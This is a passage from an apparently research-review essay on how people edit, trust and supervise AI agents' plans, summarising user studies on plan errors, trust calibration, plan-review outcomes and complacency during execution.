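The same behaviour can look common or rare depending on the unit, even within one study. The crowdworkers' 394 deletions come to more than three per person, or about one for every two plans. But the six plans had 87 lines in total, so people made fewer than four deletions for every 100 lines they saw. Cocoa's four deletions across 86 steps look like a similar rate, but the match is a coincidence. A line in the crowdworkers' plans might be a small detail within a step, such as "Confirm successful login", while a step in Cocoa might be an entire literature search. Cocoa's plans were also shorter than usual, because Feng and colleagues cut them from five or six steps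 to about three after pilot sessions so that participants could finish in time.

### Corrections and preferences

People edit plans for at least two reasons. The plan may be wrong, as when it puts both currency trades in one step, or it may be reasonable but not what this particular user wants. For example, a plan to order a Hawaiian pizza might be fine for most people, but one user might want a different size or a later delivery time.

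The crowdworker study could measure only corrections, not preferences, because its participants were running errands for an imaginary person and had no reason to care which repair shop fixed the television. The grading scale also gave them no credit for personal touches. In the Magentic-UI study, preferences were the main reason for editing before the run. Cocoa's participants were working on their own research, and most of the edits Feng and colleagues describe were about what the participant found interesting or relevant.

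Newer models make far fewer planning mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, so users will probably make fewer corrections than these findings show. Edits that express preferences are less likely to disappear, although an agent that remembers a user's choices from earlier tasks could learn some of those preferences.

### What makes people edit more in a study

Instructions have the clearest influence on how often users edit. AMBIPOM's participants, who had to keep revising until the answer was right, made dozens of edits per task. The crowdworkers had no such requirement, but their tutorial taught them how to edit, and they could reopen its instructions while working on a plan. Knowing that a trust question followed each plan may also have encouraged them to look more closely.

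He et al. also gave participants a financial reason to check the plans. On top of about £4 for half an hour's work, they paid 5 pence for each high-quality plan and 5 pence for each correct result, up to 60 pence over six tasks. A correct plan earned its 5 pence whether or not the participant had edited it, so the bonus encouraged people to find mistakes but not to make unnecessary edits. The attention checks probably raised the edit rate too, by removing people who were clicking through without reading.

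The other two studies offered no bonuses for good plans, but researchers observed the participants. Cocoa's participants spent the session on a call with a researcher who had helped build the system and had just shown them a video about its features. Participants in that position may try a feature because that seems to be the purpose of the session. Mozannar and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud, and chose tasks likely to trigger the system's features for human involvement. Their study helps explain why people edit a plan, but it would overstate how often they do so if most everyday tasks need less input.

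### What makes people leave the plan alone

A plan can look complete even if it has a serious flaw. One crowdworker thought the plans looked nice and couldn't be improved. Another found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple had clearly needed another look. This participant wanted to run a plan and then revise it based on what happened, which the study did not allow. A user who approves a plan unchanged may therefore be satisfied with it, or may be unable to judge it until she sees results.

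Unfamiliarity has a similar effect. P1 was lenient because they did not yet know what Magentic-UI needed from them. Participants in these studies had at most a short introduction before the main tasks, so experienced users might edit more. They might also edit less if they learn that the agent usually gets their kind of task right or tends to ignore their changes.

Editing also takes effort, and some interfaces add to it. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. In the crowdworker study, participants had to fix their editing mistakes by hand. Some people also don't want to be that involved. The crowdworker who complained about too much detail doubted that people need to see the whole plan, as long as the job gets done.

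### Do people edit plans in everyday use?

None of the three studies includes usage figures from a commercial product, though Mozannar and colleagues mention OpenAI's Deep Research, which asks clarifying questions, and GitHub Copilot Workspace, a coding tool with editable plans. Cocoa's week-long trial was closer to ordinary use because its seven participants chose when and how to work with the agent, but Feng and colleagues report no edit counts for it.

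I would guess that users edit plans less often in everyday use than in these studies, because they have no tutorial, no bonus and nobody watching. But their own money and time are at stake, and they have preferences that the crowdworkers lacked, so they could edit more often for some tasks. For example, someone booking a family holiday has more reason to read the plan than someone paid to book a stranger's flight.

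If a company did publish an edit rate, readers would need to know what it counted. A count of direct edits would miss nearly all the changes Gemini users make, since they change a plan by sending a message. A rate based on coding sessions where the programmer had turned on plan review would describe people who already wanted to review a plan, and it could be much higher than the rate among all users.

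A low edit rate would also be hard to interpret on its own, because someone who reads a plan carefully and finds nothing to change presses the same button as someone who never reads it. The time between the plan appearing and the user accepting it would help distinguish them, at least for long plans, since nobody can check 18 lines in two seconds.

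## Which errors in a plan do users catch, and which do they miss?

Users seem to notice when a plan conflicts with what they want, but they usually miss faults that depend on how the agent works. The best evidence comes from the plan-then-execute study, in which 248 crowdworkers reviewed plans for six errands. One plan put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent would carry out only the first. Of the 121 people who could edit that plan, about 14 got both trades done. Of the 127 who could not edit it, about 107 said they trusted it.

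### What a reader needs to know to spot an error

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) sorts errors in AI-assisted writing by what is wrong with the plan. (Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's output.) For some writing tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o produce a plan with a missing step, an unnecessary step, an inappropriate step or steps in the wrong order. They avoided glaring mistakes and chose ones an AI could make by misreading the task, so participants had to think about the plan to find them.

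These categories don't predict whether a reader will notice the error. Anyone who asked for a return trip will probably spot a missing return flight. But a missing lookup of a card number looks fine to someone who doesn't know that the payment tool needs the full number. It is therefore more useful here to sort errors by what the reader needs to know:

| Error | What the reader needs to know | Example | Plan quality |
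|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the user's preferences | What she wants | The plan books an aisle seat, but she likes the window | 5, if she never mentioned it |
| Missing requirement | What she asked for | The plan leaves out the return flight | 1 |
| Wrong or missing detail | The correct fact | The plan books an evening flight instead of a morning one | 4 |
| Step the system cannot carry out as written | The agent's tools and the rules of the plan format | The plan puts two trades in one step | 2 or 3 |
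| Error that arises only in execution | What the agent did | The plan is correct, but the agent picks the wrong itinerary | 5 |

The last column shows how each example would score on He and colleagues' scale, which runs from 1 for a plan that doesn't cover the task to 5 for a complete one. Plans that scored 1 or 2 led to a correct result only 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for plans that scored 3 or 4 and 67% for plans that scored 5.

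Edits by Magentic-UI and Cocoa users show that people catch conflicts with their preferences, at least when the plan states the choice. But nobody knows how many conflicts these users missed, because researchers learn about a preference only when a participant acts on it.

Users can't catch an error by reading the plan if the error arises only in execution. The crowdworkers' plan for a week in Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent ran on its own with the original plan, only 6% of the results for this task were correct. Across all six tasks, 235 of the 717 results from plans that scored 5 were wrong. In about half of these, the agent filled in a wrong detail, such as the wrong itinerary number, and in nearly all the rest it failed to produce a valid action. Models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo should make fewer of these mistakes.

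Errors can also be hard to find while the agent works. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an early study in which the agent's most frequent error was taking a different action from the one it described. Someone who read only the descriptions would have missed these errors. Participants also overlooked where an error began, because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself later.

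### What happened to the three flawed plans

The three flawed plans in the crowdworker study all contained steps that the system could not carry out as written. Editing clearly helped with only one of them:

| Task | Quality as written | Quality after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% / 0% | 10% / 13% |
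| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% / 72% | 66% / 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% / 42% | 36% / 52% |

In each pair, the first number is for people whose agent ran on its own after planning, and the second is for people who could check each action.

The currency plan looks complete and even includes a line confirming the sale of the dollars, but the user has to split step 2 to get both trades done.

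Few people fully repaired the plan. A full repair raises the score from 2 to 5. If 10% of people had repaired the plan and everyone else had left it alone, the average would have risen by 0.3 points, as it did in the group whose agent ran on its own. A repair rate of 13% would give the 0.4-point rise in the other group. Both rates match the share of correct results. The repair rates could have been higher if some people made the plan worse, but even if everyone who failed to repair it had lowered its score to 1, only about a third could have repaired it.

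Some participants may have noticed the fault but failed to repair it correctly, since a user who splits the step must still write a heading for the new one. Most of the 126 splits that participants made in the study were either in other plans or did not lead to a correct result in this one.

The credit card plan needed an extra step to look up the full card number, because the user gave only the last five digits. A reader could easily think the plan already does this, because its first step includes the line "Obtain credit card information". The plan also leaves out how much to repay, but in He and colleagues' example run, the agent filled in the amount correctly. The user therefore had to know which gaps the agent would fill by itself.

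Participants didn't manage this. The plan's average score fell slightly after editing, and the differences in correct results were not statistically significant. According to the paper's appendix, the agent cannot complete the task without the card search, yet when it ran the unedited plan on its own, 78% of the results counted as correct. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the task is weak evidence that users missed something important.

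The right edit to the television plan was to delete its last step, which none of the tools could carry out. But that step was supposed to send the user the reservation number she had explicitly asked for, so deleting it would look like dropping a requirement to anyone who didn't realise that the previous step already obtained the number. Editing lowered this plan's average score by a small but statistically significant amount. The group that could both edit the plan and check each action had the highest rate of correct results, 52%, but the differences between groups could be chance.

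### How to read the trust scores

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, and calculated calibrated trust in the plan as

CT = I(trust = yes, quality = 5) + I(trust = no, quality < 5)

where I(…) is 1 if both conditions in the brackets are true and 0 otherwise. The average over all participants is the share whose trust was calibrated.

For the 127 people who could not edit the plans, we can convert these averages into the share who trusted each plan. A flawed plan stayed flawed for all of them, so they scored 1 only if they distrusted it. In the group with automatic planning and execution, average calibrated trust in the currency plan was 0.11, so 89% trusted it. The averages for the other two flawed plans were 0.21 and 0.10, so 79% and 90% trusted them. For a correct plan, the average is the share who trusted it.

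| Plan | Trusted it, agent ran on its own (63 people) | Trusted it, user could check each action (64 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed) | 89% | 80% |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 79% | 89% |
| Television repair (flawed) | 90% | 97% |
| Alarm (correct) | 94% | 97% |
| Flights (correct) | 87% | 84% |
| Trip to Japan (correct) | 81% | 81% |

People trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. In the first group, people trusted the three flawed plans 86% of the time on average and the three correct plans 87% of the time. In the second group, the averages were 89% for the flawed plans and 87% for the correct ones. Across all four groups in the study, including those who could edit, the correlation between a plan's quality and whether people trusted it was only 0.06.

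This also explains why average calibrated trust was about 0.5 in every group. Three of the six original plans were correct, so someone who trusted all of them without reading them would score exactly 0.5. The researchers had expected editing plans to make people more critical, as debugging can, and so improve their calibration. Calibration did not improve, and for the alarm plan, which was correct, it was worse among people who could edit.

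The score is limited because the researchers asked about the outcome but graded the answers against the quality of the plan. In the credit card task, 79% of the fully automatic group trusted the plan and 78% of the results were correct, yet everyone who trusted it counted as miscalibrated. In the Japan task, 81% trusted the plan and counted as calibrated, although almost all of the results were wrong. The score measures whether people can tell a sound plan from a flawed one, not whether they can predict if the agent's result will be correct. The currency task is the clearest case because the plan was flawed and every unedited run failed.

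We can't use the same conversion for the scores of people who edited, because their plans no longer all had the same quality. In the currency task, people who could edit the plan but not step in later averaged 0.13, or about eight of 61 people. That average could mean that six people repaired the plan and trusted it while two left it broken and distrusted it, or that all eight distrusted a plan they hadn't repaired. Someone who repaired the plan but still doubted it would count as miscalibrated, as would someone who trusted the broken version.

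### Why did so many people trust flawed plans?

He and colleagues suggest that the plans were too plausible. All had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of what the user asked for. The researchers cite earlier work on fact-checking, in which people relied too much on a language model when it gave convincing explanations for wrong answers. This explanation fits the trust scores, but the study can't test it because every plan was tidy and no one saw the same plans in a messier form.

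Another possibility is that people didn't know the system well enough to see the faults. A human assistant who received these three plans would probably make both trades, look up the full card number and book one repair. The plans fail only because of what this agent's tools can do and because it makes one call per step. Participants had only a tutorial and about half an hour to learn the rules and do six tasks. People who rated themselves as more experienced with language models trusted the agent more overall, but they were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

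Crowdworkers might also have made little effort, since a good plan earned them only 5 pence. This probably explains some of the misses, especially among the 17 people who approved all six plans unchanged. But most of the others did make an effort. Together they made hundreds of edits, though much of their effort went into changes that didn't help. People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than people who couldn't.

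Even motivated people get tired of checking. In the AMBIPOM study, He, Kim and colleagues observed that participants often checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted answers that merely looked plausible. The participants were volunteers at a research lab who said they usually verified what a language model told them. The crowdworkers saw their tasks in random order, so fatigue should have affected flawed and correct plans about equally.

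Another possible explanation is that people could not see which actions a plan would produce. Trust scores collected after the agent ran partly test this. Every unedited run of the currency task failed, so for people who could not edit, calibrated trust in the execution is again the share who distrusted it. Distrust rose from 11% before execution to 48% afterwards among those whose agent ran on its own, and from 20% to 44% among those who could check each action. Many people who had missed the problem in the plan apparently noticed it once the agent had acted. But more than half still trusted a result with one of the two trades missing, so showing people the actions would not have been enough for everyone.

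The evidence best supports a combination of unfamiliar rules and invisible actions as the reason users missed errors. The plans' plausibility probably contributed too, because users would have checked a careless-looking plan more closely. A better experiment would put a wrong date and a format error into equally tidy plans. If users caught the date but missed the format error, plausibility could not be the main explanation. If they missed both, the case for plausibility would be much stronger.

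An agent that can take several actions within one step would not lose the second trade for the same reason as the agent in this study. But every agent has limits that a plain-language plan can hide, such as a website it cannot log into. He, Kim and colleagues inspected faulty plans that three language models had written for AMBIPOM, and found most of the faults in the links between steps rather than in the overall logic. For example, one step might expect an input that no earlier step produced. Someone reading only the step descriptions could easily miss such a fault too.

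### Do warnings, a second model or explanations help?

Ordinary software could catch some of these faults before a person reads the plan. He, Kim and colleagues suggest automatic warnings about steps that aren't connected to anything and about inputs and outputs that don't match. They propose showing them only when something looks risky, partly because people check less as they tire. They did not test the idea. Automatic warnings would suit faults that depend on the system, because the system already has a list of the tools and their requirements.

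*VeriPlan* (2025) describes a more formal version for plans that language models write for ordinary users. It combines a rule translator, a control for how flexible the rules are, and a model checker, which is software that tests whether a plan can violate a rule. A rule might require shopping to happen before cooking. The researchers tested VeriPlan with 12 people, enough to learn how people use such a tool but too few to estimate how many more errors they catch with it.

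A second language model can also review the plan. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tests this on plans for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. It measures recall, the share of real errors that the reviewing model flagged, and precision, the share of its flags that were real errors.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
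| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

If a set of plans contained 100 errors, o4-mini would flag 80 and raise about six false alarms, while DeepSeek-R1 would flag 68 and raise none. The researchers also had the planning model revise the plan and the reviewing model check it again, until the reviewer found nothing more to criticise. With these repeated reviews, Gemini 2.5's recall, the share of errors it flagged, reached 89% for several of the planning models.

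These rates are much higher than the crowdworkers' success with the currency plan, but the errors were different. The tests also measured only the models, so it is unclear how people would respond to the flags. Someone who sees no warning might assume the plan is fine and stop looking for errors the second model missed. The second model also can't check the plan against a preference the user has never stated, such as a window seat. It would make sense for the model to check whether the agent can carry out the plan and for the user to check whether it is what she wants, but this division of labour would need testing.

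*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) used planning problems in PDDL, a formal language that specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. Explanations from the language model helped people judge the plans more accurately but barely changed how much they trusted the planner. Letting the model refine its plan may have increased trust without improving judgement. That would be a problem for co-planning, where users routinely see the plan change at their request, but the study was exploratory and its formal problems are very different from everyday tasks such as booking a flight.

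The largest recent experiment on explanations in planning, reported in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), asked 131 people from Prolific to plan a family's afternoon when there were more activities than would fit. A conventional planning algorithm, not a language model, wrote the plans, and the participants chose which activities it had to include.

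Suppose a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. Cooking and the match form a conflict, a smallest set of goals that cannot all be met. Either goal alone is a correction, a smallest set of goals whose removal makes the rest possible. If the match is worth 3 points, cooking 2 and shopping 1, the best choice is to skip cooking and score 4. The real task had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and a maximum score of 27. Participants had 15 minutes and earned a bonus for getting close to the maximum.

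All participants could ask why a goal was impossible or what they would have to give up for it. One group of 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from templates. The other 66 could type their own questions or pick suggested ones, and GPT-4.1-mini translated between their words and the software that computed the conflicts. The researchers added the suggestions because pilot participants often struggled to think of questions. Users reviewing a plan with an empty comment box could have the same problem.

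People who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful than the template group did. They also asked about half as many questions, 11 on average instead of 23, partly because one of their questions could cover several of the template group's. But their plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 points compared with 20.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. About one in seven people in each group found the best possible plan. Within the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this may only mean that more motivated participants did both.

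Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, because an earlier study had found that explanations of conflicts were better than none. Their experiment also can't show whether explanations help people catch a faulty plan. The algorithm produced a plan only if it met all the goals that the participant insisted on, so the only mistakes left were about priorities, such as giving up a match to cook dinner.

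## Does plan review lead to better finished work?

Experiments with real users have not shown that plan review leads to better finished work. In three of them, the work was about equally good with or without plan editing or plan review. Another test did show a large gain, but its users were simulated by language models that also helped the agent in other ways.

### How editing broke some good plans

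In the plan-then-execute study, He and colleagues expected that editing the plan and checking the agent's actions would each improve both people's results on the six errands and their calibrated trust. The data supported none of these four hypotheses. Of the people who could edit the plan but not step in afterwards, 47% got a correct result on average, compared with 56% of those who could do both. Among people who could not edit the plan, the averages were 54% for those who could not step in and 53% for those who could. None of these differences was statistically significant.

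This doesn't prove that editing had no effect. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized differences, so it could easily have missed a gain or loss of a few points. The average also combines the currency exchange, where editing helped, with tasks where it did harm. The clearest harm was to the three plans that were already correct:

| Task | Quality as written | Quality after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
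|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% / 89% | 75% / 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% / 91% | 92% / 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% / 23% | 3% / 22% |

As before, the second number in each pair is for people who could check each action. The fall in plan quality was significant for all three tasks and for the average over all six. The fall in correct results was significant only for the alarm task.

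The alarm plan had three steps: set an alarm for 7:30 from Monday to Friday, cancel Thursday's, and set a new one for Thursday at 8 p.m. The plan needed no changes, but a user might delete the second step because it seems clumsy to set an alarm and then cancel it. Thursday's 7:30 alarm would then still go off. This example is hypothetical, because the researchers do not report which edits were harmful.

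The study's totals allow an estimate of how many good plans people spoiled. In all, 717 runs used a plan with the top score of 5. The 127 people who could not edit account for 381 of those, since each had three correct plans. The other 336 came from the people who could edit. They had started with 363 correct plans, so they must have spoiled at least 27. The true number is probably closer to 40, or about one in nine, because the 336 also include flawed plans that people had repaired, such as the 14 or so currency plans.

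The plans that editing made worse seem to have lost about three points each, since the averages in the table imply a total loss of roughly 130 points across 40 plans. A plan that drops from 5 to 2 almost never works. When the researchers left out the plans that got worse, the success rates for the alarm were 94% and 88%, almost the same as for people who could not edit. So most people either left the alarm plan alone or changed it harmlessly, and a minority broke it.

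Some of this damage was specific to the study. The editor had no undo button, and the agent's rule of one tool call per step made small edits risky. A more flexible agent might have coped with a clumsy edit. But editing can't improve the result if the plan already does everything the user wants. As models make fewer planning mistakes, users have fewer chances to fix a plan but no fewer chances to damage one. Whether review improves the result therefore depends on how often plans are wrong, and the break-even calculation in the section on costs is based on this.

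### Why a correct plan can still fail

Bad plans almost never worked, but plans that scored 3 or 4 did nearly as well as plans that scored 5 (59% correct compared with 67%). Taken at face value, these rates suggest that fixing a bad plan is essential but perfecting a decent one is hardly worthwhile.

These rates are a poor guide to how much repairing a plan would help, though, because each range of scores covers different tasks. The credit card plan scored 3, and 78% of its results were correct when the agent ran it unedited. The plan for the trip to Japan scored 5, but only 6% of its results were correct. How hard the task was to carry out mattered more than whether the plan was decent or perfect.

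Based on the success rates for each task, the trip to Japan accounted for roughly 200 of the 235 failures with a top-rated plan. For the alarm and the flights, undamaged plans worked at least 88% of the time.

The Japan plan told the agent to draw up itineraries and ask the user to select one. When the agent ran on its own, it selected one itself, usually the wrong one, and then booked hotels to match. A user who had read and approved this plan could reasonably have expected to be asked, and she could not have corrected the choice during planning because the itineraries did not exist yet.

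This was the only task on which people who could check each action got significantly more correct results. Even then, more than three quarters of the results were wrong.

### Blocksworld: when the plan is the whole task

Blocksworld, a puzzle that researchers have long used to test planning software, is useful for finding out whether a model's draft helps people plan, because a correct plan cannot fail. The player starts with coloured blocks on a table, some of them stacked, and must arrange them in a given order. The player can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. If red is on blue and the goal is blue on red, a correct plan is to lift red off blue, put it on the table, pick up blue and stack it on red.

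Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked people to solve Blocksworld planning problems and gave some of them a draft plan from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Of the 23 people who planned unaided, 17 (74%) produced a correct plan, compared with 18 of the 22 (82%) who received a draft. The difference is fewer than two people, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also found no evidence that the draft saved time or mental effort.

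The drafts were so bad that a small benefit would be unsurprising. InstructGPT solved only 41 of 600 problems (6.8%) on its own. The researchers also gave its 600 plans to a conventional planning program, which repaired all of them. The program made an average of about seven changes per plan, and the repaired plans had about 12 steps. A person given one of these drafts may have found it just as easy to start again.

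Four of the 22 people thought their draft was correct, and two of them submitted it unchanged. At a success rate of 6.8%, we would expect only one or two of the 22 drafts to be correct, so some of the four were probably wrong. The researchers see this as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because today's models are far better than InstructGPT. Better drafts might save people time or raise their success rate, but more people might also submit them without checking, which would be harmful if a draft was wrong.

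### A large gain with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, with language models playing the user. One question asks for the check digit that the Tropicos ID of the order Helotiales would have if it were an ISBN-10 number. The agent has to find the ID and then apply the check-digit formula. A user who knew the formula could add it to the plan.

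The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers compared three set-ups:

| Set-up | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Agents working alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user that ran on GPT-4o and had extra information about each task | 51.9% |

The extra information included a human-written plan for solving the task. This user raised the number of correct answers from about 49 to about 84. People who answer GAIA questions themselves get 92% right.

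Mozannar and colleagues present this as evidence for involving people in an agent's work, and it shows that a well-informed helper can make a big difference. But the simulated users gave feedback on the plan, answered when the agent got stuck, and supplied a final answer if the agent had none, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from co-planning.

The agent asked the user with extra information for help in 10% of tasks (about 16), and that user supplied the final answer in 18% (about 29). Together, these interventions could account for all of the roughly 35 extra correct answers, even if the user's comments on the plan had no effect. The human-written plans also often contained the correct answer. The researchers instructed the simulated user not to reveal it, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent gave a final answer.

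There is a better case that planning contributed when the stronger model acted as the user. The agents got about 20 more answers right, although they asked it for help in only 4.3% of tasks (about seven). The rest of the gain must have come from its feedback on the plan, final answers it supplied, or chance. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many final answers it supplied, so we can't separate these explanations.

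Magentic-UI has separate settings for co-planning and co-execution, so a run in which the user could only comment on the plan would have shown whether plan review alone leads to better finished work. The published comparison includes only agents with no user and agents with a user who could do everything.

The researchers call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users also get bored, skim plans and miss requests for help, unlike the simulated ones. More importantly, a person who asks an agent a difficult question doesn't usually have a written solution to it. The 51.9% is therefore better read as the result of working with an expert who has already solved the problem.

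### Spreadsheets with and without a plan

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison using a recent model in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. They built a Plan Mode for an agent that works in Microsoft Excel and compared it with an "Act Mode", in which the same agent starts work immediately. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Plan Mode, the agent asks clarifying questions and then shows a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps. The agent can't change the workbook until the user presses a button to run the plan.

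The 24 participants were regular spreadsheet users, and each did one task in each mode. Half of the tasks were to build a household budget or a personal schedule, and the rest were to choose a holiday or a film from a large dataset. The sessions took place in February 2026.

The finished workbooks were similar with and without Plan Mode. Budgets had a median of 9 distinct features with it and 10.5 without it, and schedules had 3 with it and 4.5 without it. For the holiday and film tasks, people based their choice on a median of 4.5 columns of data with Plan Mode and 5 without it. Participants were about equally satisfied with the results. They preferred working in Plan Mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, even though the tasks took longer (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8).

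These counts can't show whether a budget is accurate or would still be in use a month later. The tasks had no right answers, and the researchers did not grade the workbooks for quality. The study found no difference in what the workbooks contained, but that doesn't mean they were equally good.

Plan Mode did change when people said what they wanted. The researchers counted the requirements that each participant expressed, such as a new expense category or a limit on the price, and noted what had prompted them:

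| What prompted the requirement | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own initiative | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| A question from the agent | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Reading the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In Plan Mode, people stated most of their requirements before the agent started work on the spreadsheet. But the plan prompted fewer than one in ten of these, far fewer than the agent's questions did. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions it asked. Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, and two edited it directly. A version of the tool that asked questions and then started work might have performed just as well, but the study didn't include one.

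Kumar and colleagues also found that people took fewer turns to refine the spreadsheet in Plan Mode, 1.4 on average compared with 2.2. They take this as a sign that planning helped people build spreadsheets closer to their goals. That is possible, but participants would probably then have been more satisfied with the results, and they weren't. The researchers acknowledge that 24 people is a small sample and that 15-minute tasks may be too short to show a difference. They also gave a fuller tutorial for Plan Mode, which may have affected how people felt about it. They work at Microsoft, which has since added Plan Mode to Excel.

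### Robot arms in a kitchen

Success is easier to measure when a robot has a physical task, such as putting a bowl in a box. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for planning what a pair of robot arms should do at a table. The user types an instruction, GPT 5.1 turns it into a list of movements, and the user can watch these in a simulation before the real robot carries them out.

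The 35 participants each worked on one of three tasks: setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing the table. They did the same task with three versions of the interface, in varying order. One hid the plan and let them revise it only by typing new instructions. Another added a view of the plan's main steps. The full version let them open each step, play it separately and change details such as where the arm should move.

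Each task had three parts, and participants scored a point for each part that succeeded. With the full version, they revised their plans almost twice as often as with the hidden plan (6.9 times on average versus 3.7), felt more in control and understood the robot better. However, scores did not differ significantly between the versions.

The simulation probably explains part of this. All three groups of trials included it, so even people who couldn't see the plan could watch the robot miss the box, reword their instruction and try again. The experiment therefore tested whether a written plan helps someone who can already see what the agent would do. A written plan could be more valuable with agents that book flights or send emails, since most of them offer no simulation.

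Other features of the experiment made any difference in scores hard to detect. Scores ran only from 0 to 3, and participants improved as they repeated the task. Six participants also reported that similar instructions produced different plans, so luck affected their scores. An improvement of half a point might matter to someone clearing tables all day, but it could be hard to detect with 35 participants.

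### Does a plan help if nobody reviews it?

A plan can also improve an agent's work without any help from the user, by keeping the agent organised. Comparing a reviewed plan with no plan, as the spreadsheet study did, therefore doesn't show how much of any improvement came from the review.

Results for agents that plan on their own are mixed. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) reports a test of planning tools in an agent that produces design work. On eight tasks, the agent's task-completion score was 7.7 points lower without the tools and 2.1 points lower with an instruction to keep a checklist instead. Every version of the agent had other ways to keep track of the task, so the test measured only what the planning tools added. Eight tasks are also too few to be confident about a gap of this size.

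*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) found no benefit when agents wrote a plan and then carried it out without human review. The instructions covered only part of what each task required, so the agents had to work out the rest from the files and systems around them. With planning, the share of tasks completed in full stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna, and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and then followed it.

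A user reviewing such a plan might have noticed what was missing if the plan was specific enough. An experiment could test this by giving the same incomplete plans to people who know the full requirements.

Evidence from everyday work is also lacking, even for programming, where plan modes are already standard. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) looked at plan files in open-source projects and calls their effect on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes testing, in one of Salesforce's code repositories, whether changes that come with a plan file are merged faster and reverted less often than changes without one, after adjusting for the programmer and the size of the change. The results could be misleading, because programmers may write plans mostly for changes they expect to be difficult. A plan file also doesn't show whether anyone read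 the plan before the agent started.

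## Does approving a plan make users less watchful during execution?

Existing studies don't show that approving a plan makes people less watchful, but they can't rule it out. The best comparison comes from the plan-then-execute study by He and colleagues, where crowdworkers who could edit the plan supervised the agent about as well as those who couldn't. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers did not record what participants looked at, and the interface made supervisors confirm every step, so nobody in those groups could approve a plan and leave the agent to run unattended.

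### When it makes sense to watch less

A user who watches less after approving a plan may be making a good decision. Let *p* be the chance that the plan is wrong, and *e* the chance that the agent goes wrong while carrying out a sound plan. The chance that the task fails is then

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)

If one plan in five is faulty and the agent independently makes a mistake during execution in one run in ten, the risk that a run goes wrong is 28%. A user who finds and fixes every fault in the plan lowers that risk to 10%, so she can reasonably watch execution less closely. If she finds and fixes only half of the faults, the risk is 19%.

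The risk stays at about 10% or more however carefully she reads the plan, because reading it hardly changes *e*. An edit can lower *e* a little if it leaves the agent less to decide, for example by naming the 8:15 shuttle instead of "a morning shuttle". She becomes complacent if she acts as though approving the plan had also prevented the agent's mistakes in carrying it out.

The right amount of watching also differs between tasks. In the plan-then-execute study, the plans for the alarm, the flights and the trip to Japan were all correct, but when the agent ran on its own, it rarely failed at the first two tasks and almost always failed at the third. A user who approved all three plans and then watched each task equally closely would have watched the first two too much or the third too little. A stronger model lowers *e*, but the user still doesn't know which task the agent is likely to fail.

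### How researchers measure complacency

Researchers have studied complacency among pilots and other operators for decades. In a typical experiment, participants steer a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel while an automated system monitors the engine gauges. The system occasionally misses a fault, and the researchers count how many of these faults the participants catch. They can compare this count with that of people who monitor the gauges without automation. Some experiments also track eye movements or log which readings people open.

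Someone who checks a gauge as often as its reliability warrants will still miss a few faults, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. Researchers also need a standard for how often the person should have checked.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey find that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They link it to automation bias, which leads to errors of omission and commission. A user makes an error of omission if the agent books the 8:45 shuttle instead of the 8:15 and she doesn't notice because nothing alerted her. She makes an error of commission if she pays for the 8:45 because the agent proposed it. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions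 do not prevent automation bias.

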